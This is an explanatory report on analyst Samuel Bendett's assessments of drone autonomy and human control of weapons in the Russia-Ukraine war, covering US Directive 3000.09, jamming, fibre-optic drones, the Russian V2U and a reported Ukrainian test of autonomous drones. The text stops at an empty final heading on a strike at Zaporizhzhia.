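# Samuel Bendett on human control and autonomous weapons in the Ukraine war

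## Who is Samuel Bendett, and what does human control of a weapon mean?

Samuel Bendett is an American analyst of Russian military technology who writes mainly about drones, ground robots and artificial intelligence (AI). Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, much of his work has covered how the two armies use these machines against each other. He holds that both armies face strong pressure toward autonomy, meaning the transfer of tasks from people to software, largely because jamming (radio interference) cuts the link between a drone and its operator. But he also says people still direct most of the drones in the war. He describes the shift to autonomy as happening one function at a time. For example, software takes over the last part of a drone's flight while a person still approves the target.

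### Career and method

Bendett is an adviser in the Russia Studies Program at CNA, a non-profit research organisation with long ties to the US Navy. He is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and a non-resident senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), both think tanks in Washington. CNAS's *Samuel Bendett* lists native fluency in Russian and earlier work for the National Defense University and for Congress. CSIS's *Samuel Bendett* also describes him as an expert on Russian military autonomy and AI for a Defense Department information centre. At a public event on May 28, 2025, Gregory Allen, who directs CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center, said Bendett had studied Russian unmanned systems for more than a decade (transcript in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, 2025).

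He works from open sources, many in Russian: official statements, military journals, academic papers and the press. At the 2025 event he warned that this material is part of an "information competition" between the warring states, so an analyst has to work out what a ministry's statement or a published photograph actually establishes. He called the Russian government's and military's promises about AI hyperbolic and thought the actual data was probably classified.

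Bendett also has less Russian material on military AI to study than he once did. He told Jacobsen in *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War* (International Policy Digest, December 4, 2025) that before 2022, Russian military publications openly discussed how the armed forces meant to use AI, and he could research them extensively. Now he has to search widely, sometimes through a VPN or in semi-restricted sources. In 2022 the Russian defence ministry announced a military AI centre that was to act as a clearinghouse for data and projects, but he has heard nothing about it since. Russian papers on military AI still appear, but he finds them generally superficial, and three quarters of a paper may be a summary of Western sources on American or NATO programmes.

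Bendett fills part of this gap by inference. He told Jacobsen that if Ukraine is pursuing some use of AI, analysts have to assume that Russia is too, since Russian officials said before 2022 that they wanted AI for data analysis, decision-making and the operation of unmanned systems. The inference has some support, because the two armies copy each other. Bendett's example is fibre-optic drones, which an operator controls through a thin cable that jamming cannot affect. Russia fielded them at scale in 2024 and Ukraine followed. But the inference is much better evidence of what Russia is attempting than of what it has in service. Both sides had wanted uncrewed boats for years when Bendett said in May 2025 that Russians admit Ukraine has the advantage in them. For the V2U, a Russian drone often mentioned in discussions of AI, he relies mainly on Ukrainian reports, because Russia does not publicly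 acknowledge it.

Bendett is fairly open about the limits of his knowledge. When Jacobsen asked whether synthetic data could make autonomous systems more robust, he referred the question to people who work directly with AI. He also pointed out that before 2022 nobody foresaw this kind of war, and that military planners barely discussed the small attack drones that now dominate it. His work is therefore most useful for understanding what Russia says and does with drones, and less useful for assessing the software inside them. In the same interview, he urged Western militaries to cut through bureaucracy and get new technology to soldiers faster.

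### Two words that mislead

Some of the confusion about Russian drones comes from vocabulary. At the 2025 event, Allen recalled a conversation with Bendett from seven or eight years earlier, when Allen was excited by machine-translated Russian documents about military AI. Bendett explained that Russian writers who use the term "AI" do not necessarily mean machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. They may also apply it to traditional automation, which follows fixed rules. Bendett was present when Allen told this story, and then added his own caution about Russian sources.

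In American military usage, "swarm" suggests drones that coordinate among themselves. Bendett warned that Russians use the word for a group of drones, and that "almost always there's at least one operator behind each drone" in the group. He acknowledged that one pilot may sometimes direct several. A Russian announcement of an "AI swarm" could therefore refer to six pilots flying six drones with conventional autopilots.

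However, simple software can take a decision away from a person as completely as a neural network can. A ship's gun that fires at anything approaching above a certain speed needs no machine learning, and nobody chooses its individual targets. How much control people have kept depends on what the software does in an attack, however simple or sophisticated it is.

### The stages of an attack

A drone attack can be divided into five stages. Navigation brings the drone to an area where there may be something to attack. Detection is noticing that a shape in the camera picture could be a vehicle, a gun or a soldier. Target selection singles out one of these possible targets. Target approval is when a person decides that the drone may attack it. In the final approach, the drone steers into the target.

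With an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone, people do all of this. The operator wears goggles and sees what the drone's camera sees. According to Kateryna Bondar, who presented the Ukrainian side at the CSIS event, such a drone cost about $200 to $1,000 and flew five to 15 kilometres. In *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS analysis from mid-2026, Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people for a typical strike with one FPV drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides to attack. The person who approves the strike may therefore not be the one flying the drone.

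Developers add autonomy by attaching a module, essentially a chip that can interpret video on board the drone. Bondar described its two main functions as navigation, including the last stretch to the target, and object recognition, with the software marking objects on the operator's screen. When software steers the drone over that last stretch, engineers call it terminal guidance. The table shows which stages people and software handle in three simplified cases.

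| Stage | Ordinary FPV drone | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Person | Person | Person or software |
| Detection | Person | Person, sometimes with software marking objects | Software |
| Target selection | Person | Person, sometimes from software's suggestions | Software |
| Target approval | Person | Person | No separate step |
| Final approach | Person | Software | Software |

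Three terms for human control follow from these stages. A weapon has a *human in the loop* if a person must approve each attack. It has a *human on the loop* if it can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, because it attacks unless the person stops it.

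The middle column of the table shows the case Bendett described in May 2025. He said Russian drones increasingly had a "target lock" but still needed an operator to direct them and approve the target. Bendett agreed with an example from Allen, in which an operator flies a drone by remote control, sees a soldier on a motorcycle and marks him as the target. The software then keeps the moving motorcycle in view and flies the drone into it. The most important distinction is that this drone is autonomous in its final approach but not in target selection, and calling the whole machine "autonomous" or "human-controlled" hides that difference.

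A drone that navigates autonomously is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. A long-range drone that flies itself hundreds of kilometres to coordinates a person has entered does not choose what to attack. But if a pilot flew a drone by hand to a stretch of road and then switched on software that attacks the first truck it finds, the drone would be an autonomous weapon. Bendett uses "autonomous" more loosely. In 2025 he said that Russian drones with target lock were "not autonomous UAVs" (unmanned aerial vehicles) because they could not fly on their own and because an operator had to approve the target. Only the need for approval counts under the definitions above.

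The terms also don't form a neat scale from more control to less. The drone chasing the motorcycle has a human in the loop, but once it has locked on and the radio link drops, nobody can call it back if the rider turns out to be a civilian. A supervisor on the loop with a working link could still stop an attack at that point.

### The American rules: Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department bases its policy on autonomy on similar distinctions. It first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the revised text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. The directive binds American forces, not Russian or Ukrainian ones, but its definitions are precise enough to apply to other countries' weapons.

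The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ..." from its operator. The category includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, supervised ones as having a human on the loop, and fully autonomous ones as having a human out of the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the directive's 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change looks minor, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

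Two details of the definitions matter for drones in Ukraine. First, the department counts terminal guidance as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over the decision to select the target. Software may also find, track and rank possible targets and point them out, on the same condition. The directive has no separate stage of approval, so a person who accepts the software's suggestion has, in its terms, selected the target. The motorcycle drone is therefore semi-autonomous. Second, the definitions limit how broad an operator's instruction may be. An operator who sends a weapon against one column of tanks in view has selected its targets, because a particular formation is a specific target group. A model of tank is not, so an operator who tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain type has left the selection to the machine.

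The category's boundary is still unclear, because it includes "fire and forget" munitions, which lock on to something after launch, when the operator may no longer be able to intervene. For these, the department relies on training and tactics to maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator had in mind. Whether a person has really selected the target therefore depends partly on what else is nearby.

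Under the directive's general standard, both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment here means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. Its briefing also quotes a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term" that can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. American policy therefore does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports, and does not require a human in the loop. Other governments prefer different wording. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while the British defence ministry uses the phrase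 "appropriate human oversight" in its rules.

The directive does require testing and review. Weapons of both kinds must work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and the department's definition of failure explicitly includes failures caused by jamming, decoys or software errors. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

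Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, mainly those that defend bases, drones or crewed vehicles against incoming missiles or other equipment under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirement in cases of urgent military need. In American service, an FPV drone with terminal guidance, like the ones Bendett describes, would go through ordinary testing and legal review. If a software update then allowed the same drone to pick its own targets, it would need the senior officials' approval, even though it would look the same from outside.

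It is hard to tell how the review works in practice. The department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Laws Congress has passed since 2024 require the secretary of defense to report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to notify Congress of any waiver.

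The directive may soon change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. On September 23, almost three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the senior review as a current requirement. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job in 2022 was to revise the directive, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the current version was already meant to adapt to new technology. Bondar and Mande want a wider definition of "autonomous weapon." They argue that people still take the term to mean the drone or missile, although the decision to strike may be made in the software that assigns targets to many drones at once.

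## Why does Bendett think jamming pushes both sides toward autonomous targeting?

Bendett's argument starts with the radio link between an FPV drone and its pilot. The drone sends back video and the pilot sends steering commands, and if either signal fails, the pilot can no longer aim. Bondar and Mande similarly write in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that most of today's drones become useless once jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link. Jammers have also become smaller and more common. At the May 2025 CSIS event, Bendett said that before 2022 Russia built large vehicle-mounted jammers, whose strong signals make them easy targets in this war. The emphasis is now on equipment soldiers can carry, such as a jammer in a backpack.

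An army can respond to jamming by making its drones rely less on outside signals. Cook (2024), in *Ukraine's AI Drone Gamble*, quotes Bendett as saying that the main goal of this work is to "sever the dependence on communication" with both the operator and the navigation satellites. Software that recognises the ground below can replace satellite navigation, and terminal guidance can replace the pilot over the last stretch. In May 2025 Bendett said that Russian drones with target lock are "impervious to electronic warfare" once the operator has approved the target, because they no longer communicate with the operator. Until the drone locks on, however, the operator needs a working video feed to find and approve a target, so jamming can still defeat the attack.

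Finally, an army whose drones get through jamming has an advantage until its enemy copies the software or finds a way to stop it, and Bendett expects each side to do so as fast as it can.

### One truck, three drones

Suppose a pilot sees a supply truck ten kilometres away with a jammer on its roof. With an ordinary FPV drone, he has to steer it all the way to the truck, and the jamming gets stronger as it approaches. In open air, radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. When the drone is 100 metres from the truck, it is a hundred times closer to the jammer than to the pilot, so the signal from a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter would be about 10,000 times stronger there than the pilot's. The drone is also flying low by then, so a hill may block the pilot's signal even without jamming. He loses control in the last few seconds and the drone misses. The jammer may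 even belong to his own side. According to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia’s fiber optic drones flood the battlefield* (2025), units in the same sector often switch on their jammers without coordinating.

With terminal guidance, a pilot finds a truck and approves it as a target while the picture is still clear. The software then tracks the truck in the camera image and steers toward it, so the drone no longer needs the link to the pilot when a jammer cuts it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of such a drone outside Kyiv. The pilot selected a car moving along a dirt road, and once the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The drone's maker, The Fourth Law, designed the software to take over for the last 500 metres. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield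 edge* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without this kind of help.

Finally, suppose the truck is on a road too far behind the front for any link to reach. The crew sends a drone to search the road and attack any truck it finds. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert on electronic warfare, describes this kind of instruction in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*. In his example, the crew shows the software what a warehouse looks like, gives the drone a direction and tells it to attack the first warehouse it sees. No person approves the particular truck or warehouse, so the drone is an autonomous weapon.

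The jammer on the truck is a good reason to use terminal guidance but not to let software choose the target, because the pilot could see the truck and approve it before the link dropped. Jamming creates pressure for a searching drone only when it cuts the link before anything worth attacking comes into view. Even then, a person can approve a fixed target such as a fuel depot before launch and leave only the navigation to software. The military case for autonomous target selection is therefore strongest for moving targets far behind the front, since nobody knows at launch exactly what will be there.

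Both armies are moving toward autonomous targeting. In May 2026 the newsletter Trench Art described Ukrainian Hornet drones that autonomously hunt for supply trucks as far as 100 miles from the front. Beskrestnov expects jamming to cover all of Russia eventually, which would rule out satellite navigation for long-range strikes. Bondar reports in CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) that those of Russia's V2U drones that Ukraine has examined lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. She concludes that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous system, and names jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and mass attrition as the pressures behind it.

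Bendett mostly describes jamming as pushing both sides only as far as terminal guidance. In a January 2025 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he and David Kirichenko wrote that Russian claims that drones were already determining their own targets probably referred only to image recognition and terminal guidance. He attributes the further move to autonomous targeting to several other pressures.

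### Operators, soldiers and mass attacks

One reason is the danger to drone crews. Bendett and Pinelis (2024), in *How the West Can Match Russia in Drone Innovation*, observe that each side hunts the other's drone operators as priority targets. They see a repeated Russian focus on reducing the operator's role in combat, possibly to the point of removing FPV operators altogether. In December 2025, Bendett told Jacobsen that minimising the connection between machine and operator was "currently the most viable approach" in a war where operators are targets.

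The Cipher Brief's 2026 essay *Human vs. Machine* cites one Ukrainian brigade that reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in a single week. But danger to operators is also an argument for moving them farther away, which requires a better communications link, not autonomy. According to the essay, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country in the near term, with full autonomy as the ultimate goal.

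Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Bendett and Kirichenko wrote that the disparity with Russia left it no choice but to make the most of technology along an 800-mile front. The Cipher Brief puts Ukrainian front-line units at 50 to 60 percent of their authorised strength, and some at 30 percent. Drones do not automatically fix the shortage. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and FPV drones, but according to the Modern War Institute essay, the machines still needed many people to operate them.

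Terminal guidance may save drones, since fewer of them miss, but someone still has to fly each one to its target. An army needs far fewer operators only if one person can supervise several drones or if the drones can work without an operator. A shortage of soldiers is therefore a stronger reason than jamming to give up human approval of targets.

Bendett told Jacobsen in December 2025 that Russia will continue its assaults as long as it has enough soldiers. If it reaches a breaking point, he said, it will probably shift toward "a higher-tech approach", though nobody can know what that would look like. This is vaguer than a prediction of autonomous weapons. If Bondar is right about the V2U, Russia has already tried such weapons while it still had enough soldiers to continue its assaults.

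He also describes pressure toward autonomy from the enemy's machines. In *Military AI Drones Could Take Over Future Warfare, Experts Warn* (Mizokami 2024), he predicts that military autonomy will at some point become cheap enough to field in large numbers. People may then struggle to defend against robots attacking on land, at sea and in the air at once, so defenders would turn to autonomy as well, and "some key battlefield functions may have to pass to non-human agents." He still expects humans to remain essential. Defensive technology has so far lagged behind this prediction. According to RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026), Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets can in theory engage drones autonomously, but crews rarely if ever use that mode, and remote control by a person works better.

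### Copying and countering

Bendett thinks these pressures act on both armies because neither can keep an advantage for long. In the Modern War Institute essay, he and Kirichenko write that the adversary copies or counters each new technology, which sets off another round of innovation. Bendett told Cook in April 2024 that the two sides would try to copy each other's AI successes "in the shortest time possible." The pattern extends to organisation. Ukraine's president signed a decree creating a separate drone force in February 2024, and Russia announced its own that December.

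The cycle has also become much faster. At the 2025 CSIS event, Bendett said that the time to develop, test and evaluate a new system had fallen from years to weeks, or several months at most. Bondar said at the same event that Ukraine's military could test a commercial system, select it and sign a contract within a week. This is partly because much of the technology is already for sale. *Ukraine Rolls Out Dozens of AI Systems* (Hunder, 2024) reported on Ukrainian software for reaching targets without a pilot. In it, Bendett called the solutions relatively simple and often based on commercial products that existed before the war, and said their use was still small in scale. Volunteers can buy a chip and adapt existing software without a long state programme, and so can their opponents. Short cycles leave little time for testing, which is why Bendett and Pinelis worry about AI assurance.

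How much an army gains from the software is uncertain, because the published hit rates conflict. In July 2024 Max Makarchuk, the AI lead at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, said that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50 percent of the time and that the rate was constantly falling. New pilots did worse, according to the Reuters report carried by NDTV. In *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, Nover cites an unnamed official who predicted that same summer that AI-guided drones could reach 80 percent. Bondar's figures from March 2025 start much lower. She says in Breaking Defense (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so one or two drones can often do the work of eight or nine.

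An 80 percent hit rate would be roughly two to three times what pilots achieve now by Makarchuk's baseline, while Bondar's baseline implies an improvement of about 3.5 to eight times. The baselines may measure different things, and jamming may have worsened between the two dates. Either gain would be large enough for an enemy to want to copy it. But the 80 percent was a forecast, and none of these numbers comes from a controlled comparison of similar crews and targets.

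Estimates of drone numbers are also hard to reconcile. Bendett said in May 2025 that Ukraine used about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and Russia probably up to 4 million. Bondar put Ukrainian production at 2 million for 2024 and expected up to 5 million in 2025, while the Australian Army Research Centre gives 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. The Ukrainian figures are roughly compatible, since Ukraine may not have used every drone it made in a year. The Russian figures differ more, as Bendett and Kirichenko quote President Putin's figure of about 1.4 million military drones produced in 2024, around a third of Bendett's upper estimate for use. Volunteer workshops and imported Chinese quadcopters could account for some of the gap.

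### The fibre-optic alternative

The main objection to the jamming argument is that an army can use fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot but don't need a radio link. In the example of the truck, the jammer on the roof would do nothing, and the pilot would have a clear picture until impact. He could also change his mind at the last moment, which he can't do with a drone that has locked on and lost its link. Because the cable isn't limited by the radio horizon, the drone can also fly into a hangar or behind a hill without losing contact.

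Russia turned to fibre-optic drones partly because of the weaknesses of AI. In 2023 and 2024 both sides were looking to software to beat jamming. The Kyiv Independent reports that Russian engineers looked for an alternative because autonomous targeting was often less reliable than a capable pilot and needed more expensive hardware on the drone. The first fibre-optic model used on a large scale, the Knyaz Vandal Novgorodsky, appeared in Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Sutea (2026), in *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, credits these drones with helping to force Ukraine out of Kursk by March 2025. Ukraine then copied them and within months had approved more than 80 designs of its own.

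Cable has costs, however. The spool needs a larger frame and battery, which makes the drone slower, less agile and easier to shoot down. It also takes up weight that could have gone to explosives. Reported ranges have grown quickly:

| Source and date | Reported range |
|---|---|
| Kyiv Independent, spring 2025 | Mostly 10 km in one Ukrainian unit, with 20 km spools in testing |
| CSIS event, May 2025 | Up to 40 or 50 km, according to Ukrainian manufacturers |
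| Sutea, February 2026 | Over 30 km, and about 40 km for one Ukrainian model |

Tom's Hardware's *Russia has reportedly improved the range of its jam-proof optical drones* repeats an even higher claim, of more than 40 miles (about 65 kilometres). Claims can differ even for a single model. In autumn 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington noted that one Russian blogger gave the cable-guided Molniya-2 a range of 20 kilometres, while another mentioned a 40-kilometre cable. Drones that reach the longest claimed ranges may also carry only a very small warhead.

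Fibre doesn't remove the other pressures either. Each drone still needs a pilot, so fibre doesn't help an army that is short of people. It may also put pilots at greater risk, since the used cable shines in sunlight and can lead the enemy back to the launch position. A Ukrainian drone commander told the Kyiv Independent that crews should move more often for this reason.

Even so, Russia has relied heavily on cable. Axe (2026) reports in *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* that by August 2026 most of Russia's small FPV drones used fibre. For heavier attack drones that fly too far for a cable, Russia had mostly switched to mesh radio, a network of many connected transmitters that is harder to jam. Both solutions keep a link to the operator. Ukraine has relied more on software. Trench Art reports that Ukraine began using AI targeting on a large scale on FPV drones in 2025 and on mid-range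 drones in 2026, and that this largely solved the jamming problem.

Jamming therefore pushes armies to protect the link or to do without it, and autonomy is only one of the options. Bendett knows this, having closely followed fibre-optic drones, which he described to the Kyiv Independent as a raw technology that had proved itself in combat. But he has also said that minimising the connection between machine and operator is the most viable approach, which is hard to reconcile with the success of fibre-optic drones, since they depend on an unbroken connection. His claim is more convincing for attacks beyond the reach of a cable or a reliable radio network.

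### What fits on board

Jamming also limits how capable an autonomous drone can be. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines whether general-purpose models could fly combat drones. Large models can make complex decisions that depend on context, but they need more memory and power than a small drone can carry. They would probably have to run on computers elsewhere and control the drone over a link that an enemy can jam. Small models can run on the drone and respond quickly, but they handle a narrower range of tasks.

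This trade-off complicates the jamming argument. Following a truck that a pilot has already marked is a narrow task that a small model can do without a link. Deciding whether an unfamiliar truck is military, or whether the people beside it are civilians, depends much more on context. Where jamming creates the most demand for software that chooses targets, it also cuts the drone off from the large models best suited to choosing them. GovAI finds that even these models have not yet shown reliable performance in variable conditions and are too slow for many of a drone's tasks.

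The constraint may loosen fairly soon. If current trends in hardware and model efficiency hold, GovAI expects that systems as capable as today's best AI will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones. That estimate covers only what a drone could physically carry, and the models would also have to become faster and better at the job. GovAI expects militaries to put sophisticated autonomy on small numbers of large, expensive drones first, and advises the US military to keep training large numbers of pilots for the foreseeable future.

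## How much do people still decide, and have the strikes reported in 2026 changed that?

People still fly most of the drones in Ukraine and choose most of their targets, as Bendett said throughout 2025. But Russia probably has at least one model, the V2U, that attacks without anyone's approval. Two reports published in 2026 also describe attacks in which software partly or wholly chose the target.

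### Bendett's assessments, 2023–2025

In November 2023, *New Scientist* reported that Ukraine might be using a drone that attacked people without human control. Knight (2023) writes in *Anduril’s New Drone Killer Is Locked on to AI-Powered Warfare* that Bendett had not been able to confirm this. Bendett returned to the question several times over the next two years. The table separates what he said the armies wanted from what he said they were using.

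| Date and source | What the armies want | What they use |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Knight | Both sides are experimenting a lot | He could not confirm attacks without human control |
| January 2024, Bendett and Pinelis | Russia is trying to automate the "entire kill chain" | Rumours of Russian AI-enabled FPV drones, which are hard to prove |
| January 2025, Modern War Institute | Both sides want less operator involvement, and Ukraine plans AI-enabled swarms | On the Russian side, probably image recognition and terminal guidance |
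| May 2025, CSIS | Russia wants greater autonomy | Target lock, once an operator has approved the target |
| December 2025, Jacobsen | Both sides want to depend less on the link to the operator | Mostly human-controlled drones, with small-scale use of AI under human oversight |

A kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to destroying it, so an army that automated all of it would have an autonomous weapon. In May 2025 Bendett described Russia's aim more cautiously, saying its military wanted AI for data analysis, decision-making and faster action, and "not necessarily to create the killbots." The two descriptions are somewhat inconsistent.

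Plans have also been poor predictors of what reaches the front. In January 2025, Bendett and Kirichenko reported an expectation that Ukraine would field AI-enabled swarms that year. In December, Bendett told Jacobsen that fully autonomous swarms had still not appeared.

### The Shturm and the Ovod

One claim Bendett has weighed concerns the Shturm 1.2, a heavy Russian quadcopter from August 2023. A volunteer group called Tsar's Wolves announced that it could make decisions and drop munitions independently of its operator. But by the group's own description, the operator first places a crosshair on a target, and the drone then calculates the time and distance and releases its load. A person therefore selects and approves the target, and the software only times the release, a calculation mechanical bombsights could already make in the Second World War.

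Another volunteer group claimed that the Ovod ("Gadfly"), a small FPV drone, had been used in combat and that its onboard AI let it attack both stationary and moving targets with up to 90 percent accuracy.

Bendett and Pinelis had no proof of either claim, so they asked whether such drones were technically plausible. In support, they noted that some companies sold AI software for small drones for less than $50, and that a Swiss-based team had just built a racing drone, Swift, that beat human pilots. Swift used a neural network to work out its position from its onboard camera. But some commentators cautioned that it coped badly with sudden physical changes, such as a shift in the weather, while human pilots recover quickly from mistakes. Onboard AI can also use a lot of power, which is a bigger problem for the small Ovod than for the Shturm. Bendett and Pinelis concluded that the volunteers'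 plans might not be far-fetched, but that some of the drones would probably change or never reach the front.

This is a sensible way to treat an advertisement, but the essay is not entirely consistent. Bendett and Pinelis say AI-enabled Russian FPV drones are rumoured to be at the front, yet elsewhere they compare American weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous ones "being fielded in Russia today."

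Bendett and Kirichenko were just as careful with official claims. In October 2024 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said AI-powered drones were playing a pivotal role in Ukraine but gave no details. Bendett and Kirichenko judged that Russian military AI probably helped mainly with data analysis and quick decisions.

### Why people kept the decision

Bendett's main explanation is that the software handles change poorly. He told Jacobsen that Ukrainian operators worried that AI-enabled systems do not always adapt quickly to even minor changes on the battlefield, which human intuition can often handle better. He conceded that people often become disoriented on the battlefield too.

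The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage published in January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years still called it "raw". He said it usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but on quadcopters near the front it had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target from 500 metres away.

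Bondar reports longer ranges than the manufacturer does. In CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from early 2025, she writes that the range of target recognition had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two in ideal conditions. The manufacturer was talking about cheap FPV cameras, which may explain the difference. Bondar also writes that AI can counter camouflage that fools the human eye, but she lists camouflaged targets among the problems that have slowed its use.

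These examples concern vehicles, and people are harder to classify. Software that can distinguish a person from a tree may still be unable to identify whether that person is a soldier. Bendett told Jacobsen that the line between combatants and civilians in Ukraine is not always clear, so a military AI could make the wrong choice.

Mistakes in choosing a target can do more harm than mistakes in the final approach. If terminal guidance loses track of a truck that a pilot has approved, the army has usually wasted a cheap drone, but software that picks the wrong target may kill civilians or the army's own soldiers. Armies therefore had good reason to automate the final approach first and leave target approval to people.

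### How much the analysts agree

Both Bondar and the Institute for the Study of War supported Bendett's general picture in 2025. Bondar wrote that autonomy, meaning a system's ability to pursue goals independently in unpredictable conditions, did not yet exist on the battlefield. People still decided whether to attack, and operators could override autonomous functions. Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using AI drones on a large scale.

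However, these three findings are not independent. The institute cites Bondar's paper for its judgement about scale, and elsewhere it cites the January 2025 essay by Bendett and Kirichenko and the CSIS event at which Bendett and Bondar both spoke. The agreement shows that well-informed analysts read the same public evidence in the same way, but it is weaker evidence about anything the armies kept secret.

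### The V2U

The institute's paper also contains the best early evidence against Bendett's account. On May 18, 2025, ten days before he spoke at CSIS, a Ukrainian expert on radio warfare observed six Russian drones flying as a group, with wings in different colours so that they could recognise one another. Each reportedly had a three-kilogram warhead, a range of up to 80 kilometres and a small Nvidia Jetson computer to process video. The drones reportedly navigated by the terrain, then detected, classified and selected targets without an operator authorising the strike.

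The institute does not name the drone, but its description closely matches the V2U. In CSIS's April 2026 report on Russian drones, Bondar writes that V2Us use visual markings to coordinate in groups. The missing communications parts had led her to think Russia had fielded a fully autonomous system, and she also cites behaviour observed in battle, including independent target selection.

The missing parts show that nobody could have approved the target during the flight, but a drone without a radio could still be flying to a fixed point that someone entered before launch. The observed behaviour is better evidence that the software chose the target, because a drone with no link that reliably hits moving vehicles must be finding them itself. Almost all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but its analysts are also in the best position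 to know because they have the wreckage.

Even if the V2U is an autonomous weapon, Bendett could still be right about most drones. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russia was launching 30 to 50 of the coloured-wing drones a day, or at most about 1,500 a month. At the CSIS event, Bendett said the two armies were launching hundreds of thousands of drones a month. At those rates, the V2U would have made up less than one percent of the total.

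### The Ukrainian test of 2024

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist reported on a Ukrainian test held around mid-2024 near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, citing Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to dev.ua's retelling, the crew flew ten quadcopters three to five kilometres, which took about ten minutes, and the drones then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the drones were instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers.

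If the account is accurate, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons by any definition in use. People chose the area and when to launch. Software detected and selected the targets and controlled the final approach, and nobody approved a particular target.

The evidence is thin, however. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), nobody watched the drones kill anyone. Human-piloted drones flew over afterwards and found a "couple" of dead soldiers, and the testers inferred that the autonomous drones had killed them. That inference could be wrong, since the front line is full of other weapons that could have killed the soldiers.

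Kokhanovskyy says that he knows the project first-hand but that his present company did not take part, according to PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat*. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, because he is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that need a person only at the last step. He wants Ukraine to relax its rules against fully autonomous targeting at that stage.

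The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Officially, Ukraine does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. A Ukrainian commander quoted by InternetUA said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. These statements could both be true if the test was a single experiment that the army did not repeat. The test also does not confirm the report that Bendett could not verify in 2023, because the test took place months later.

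### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

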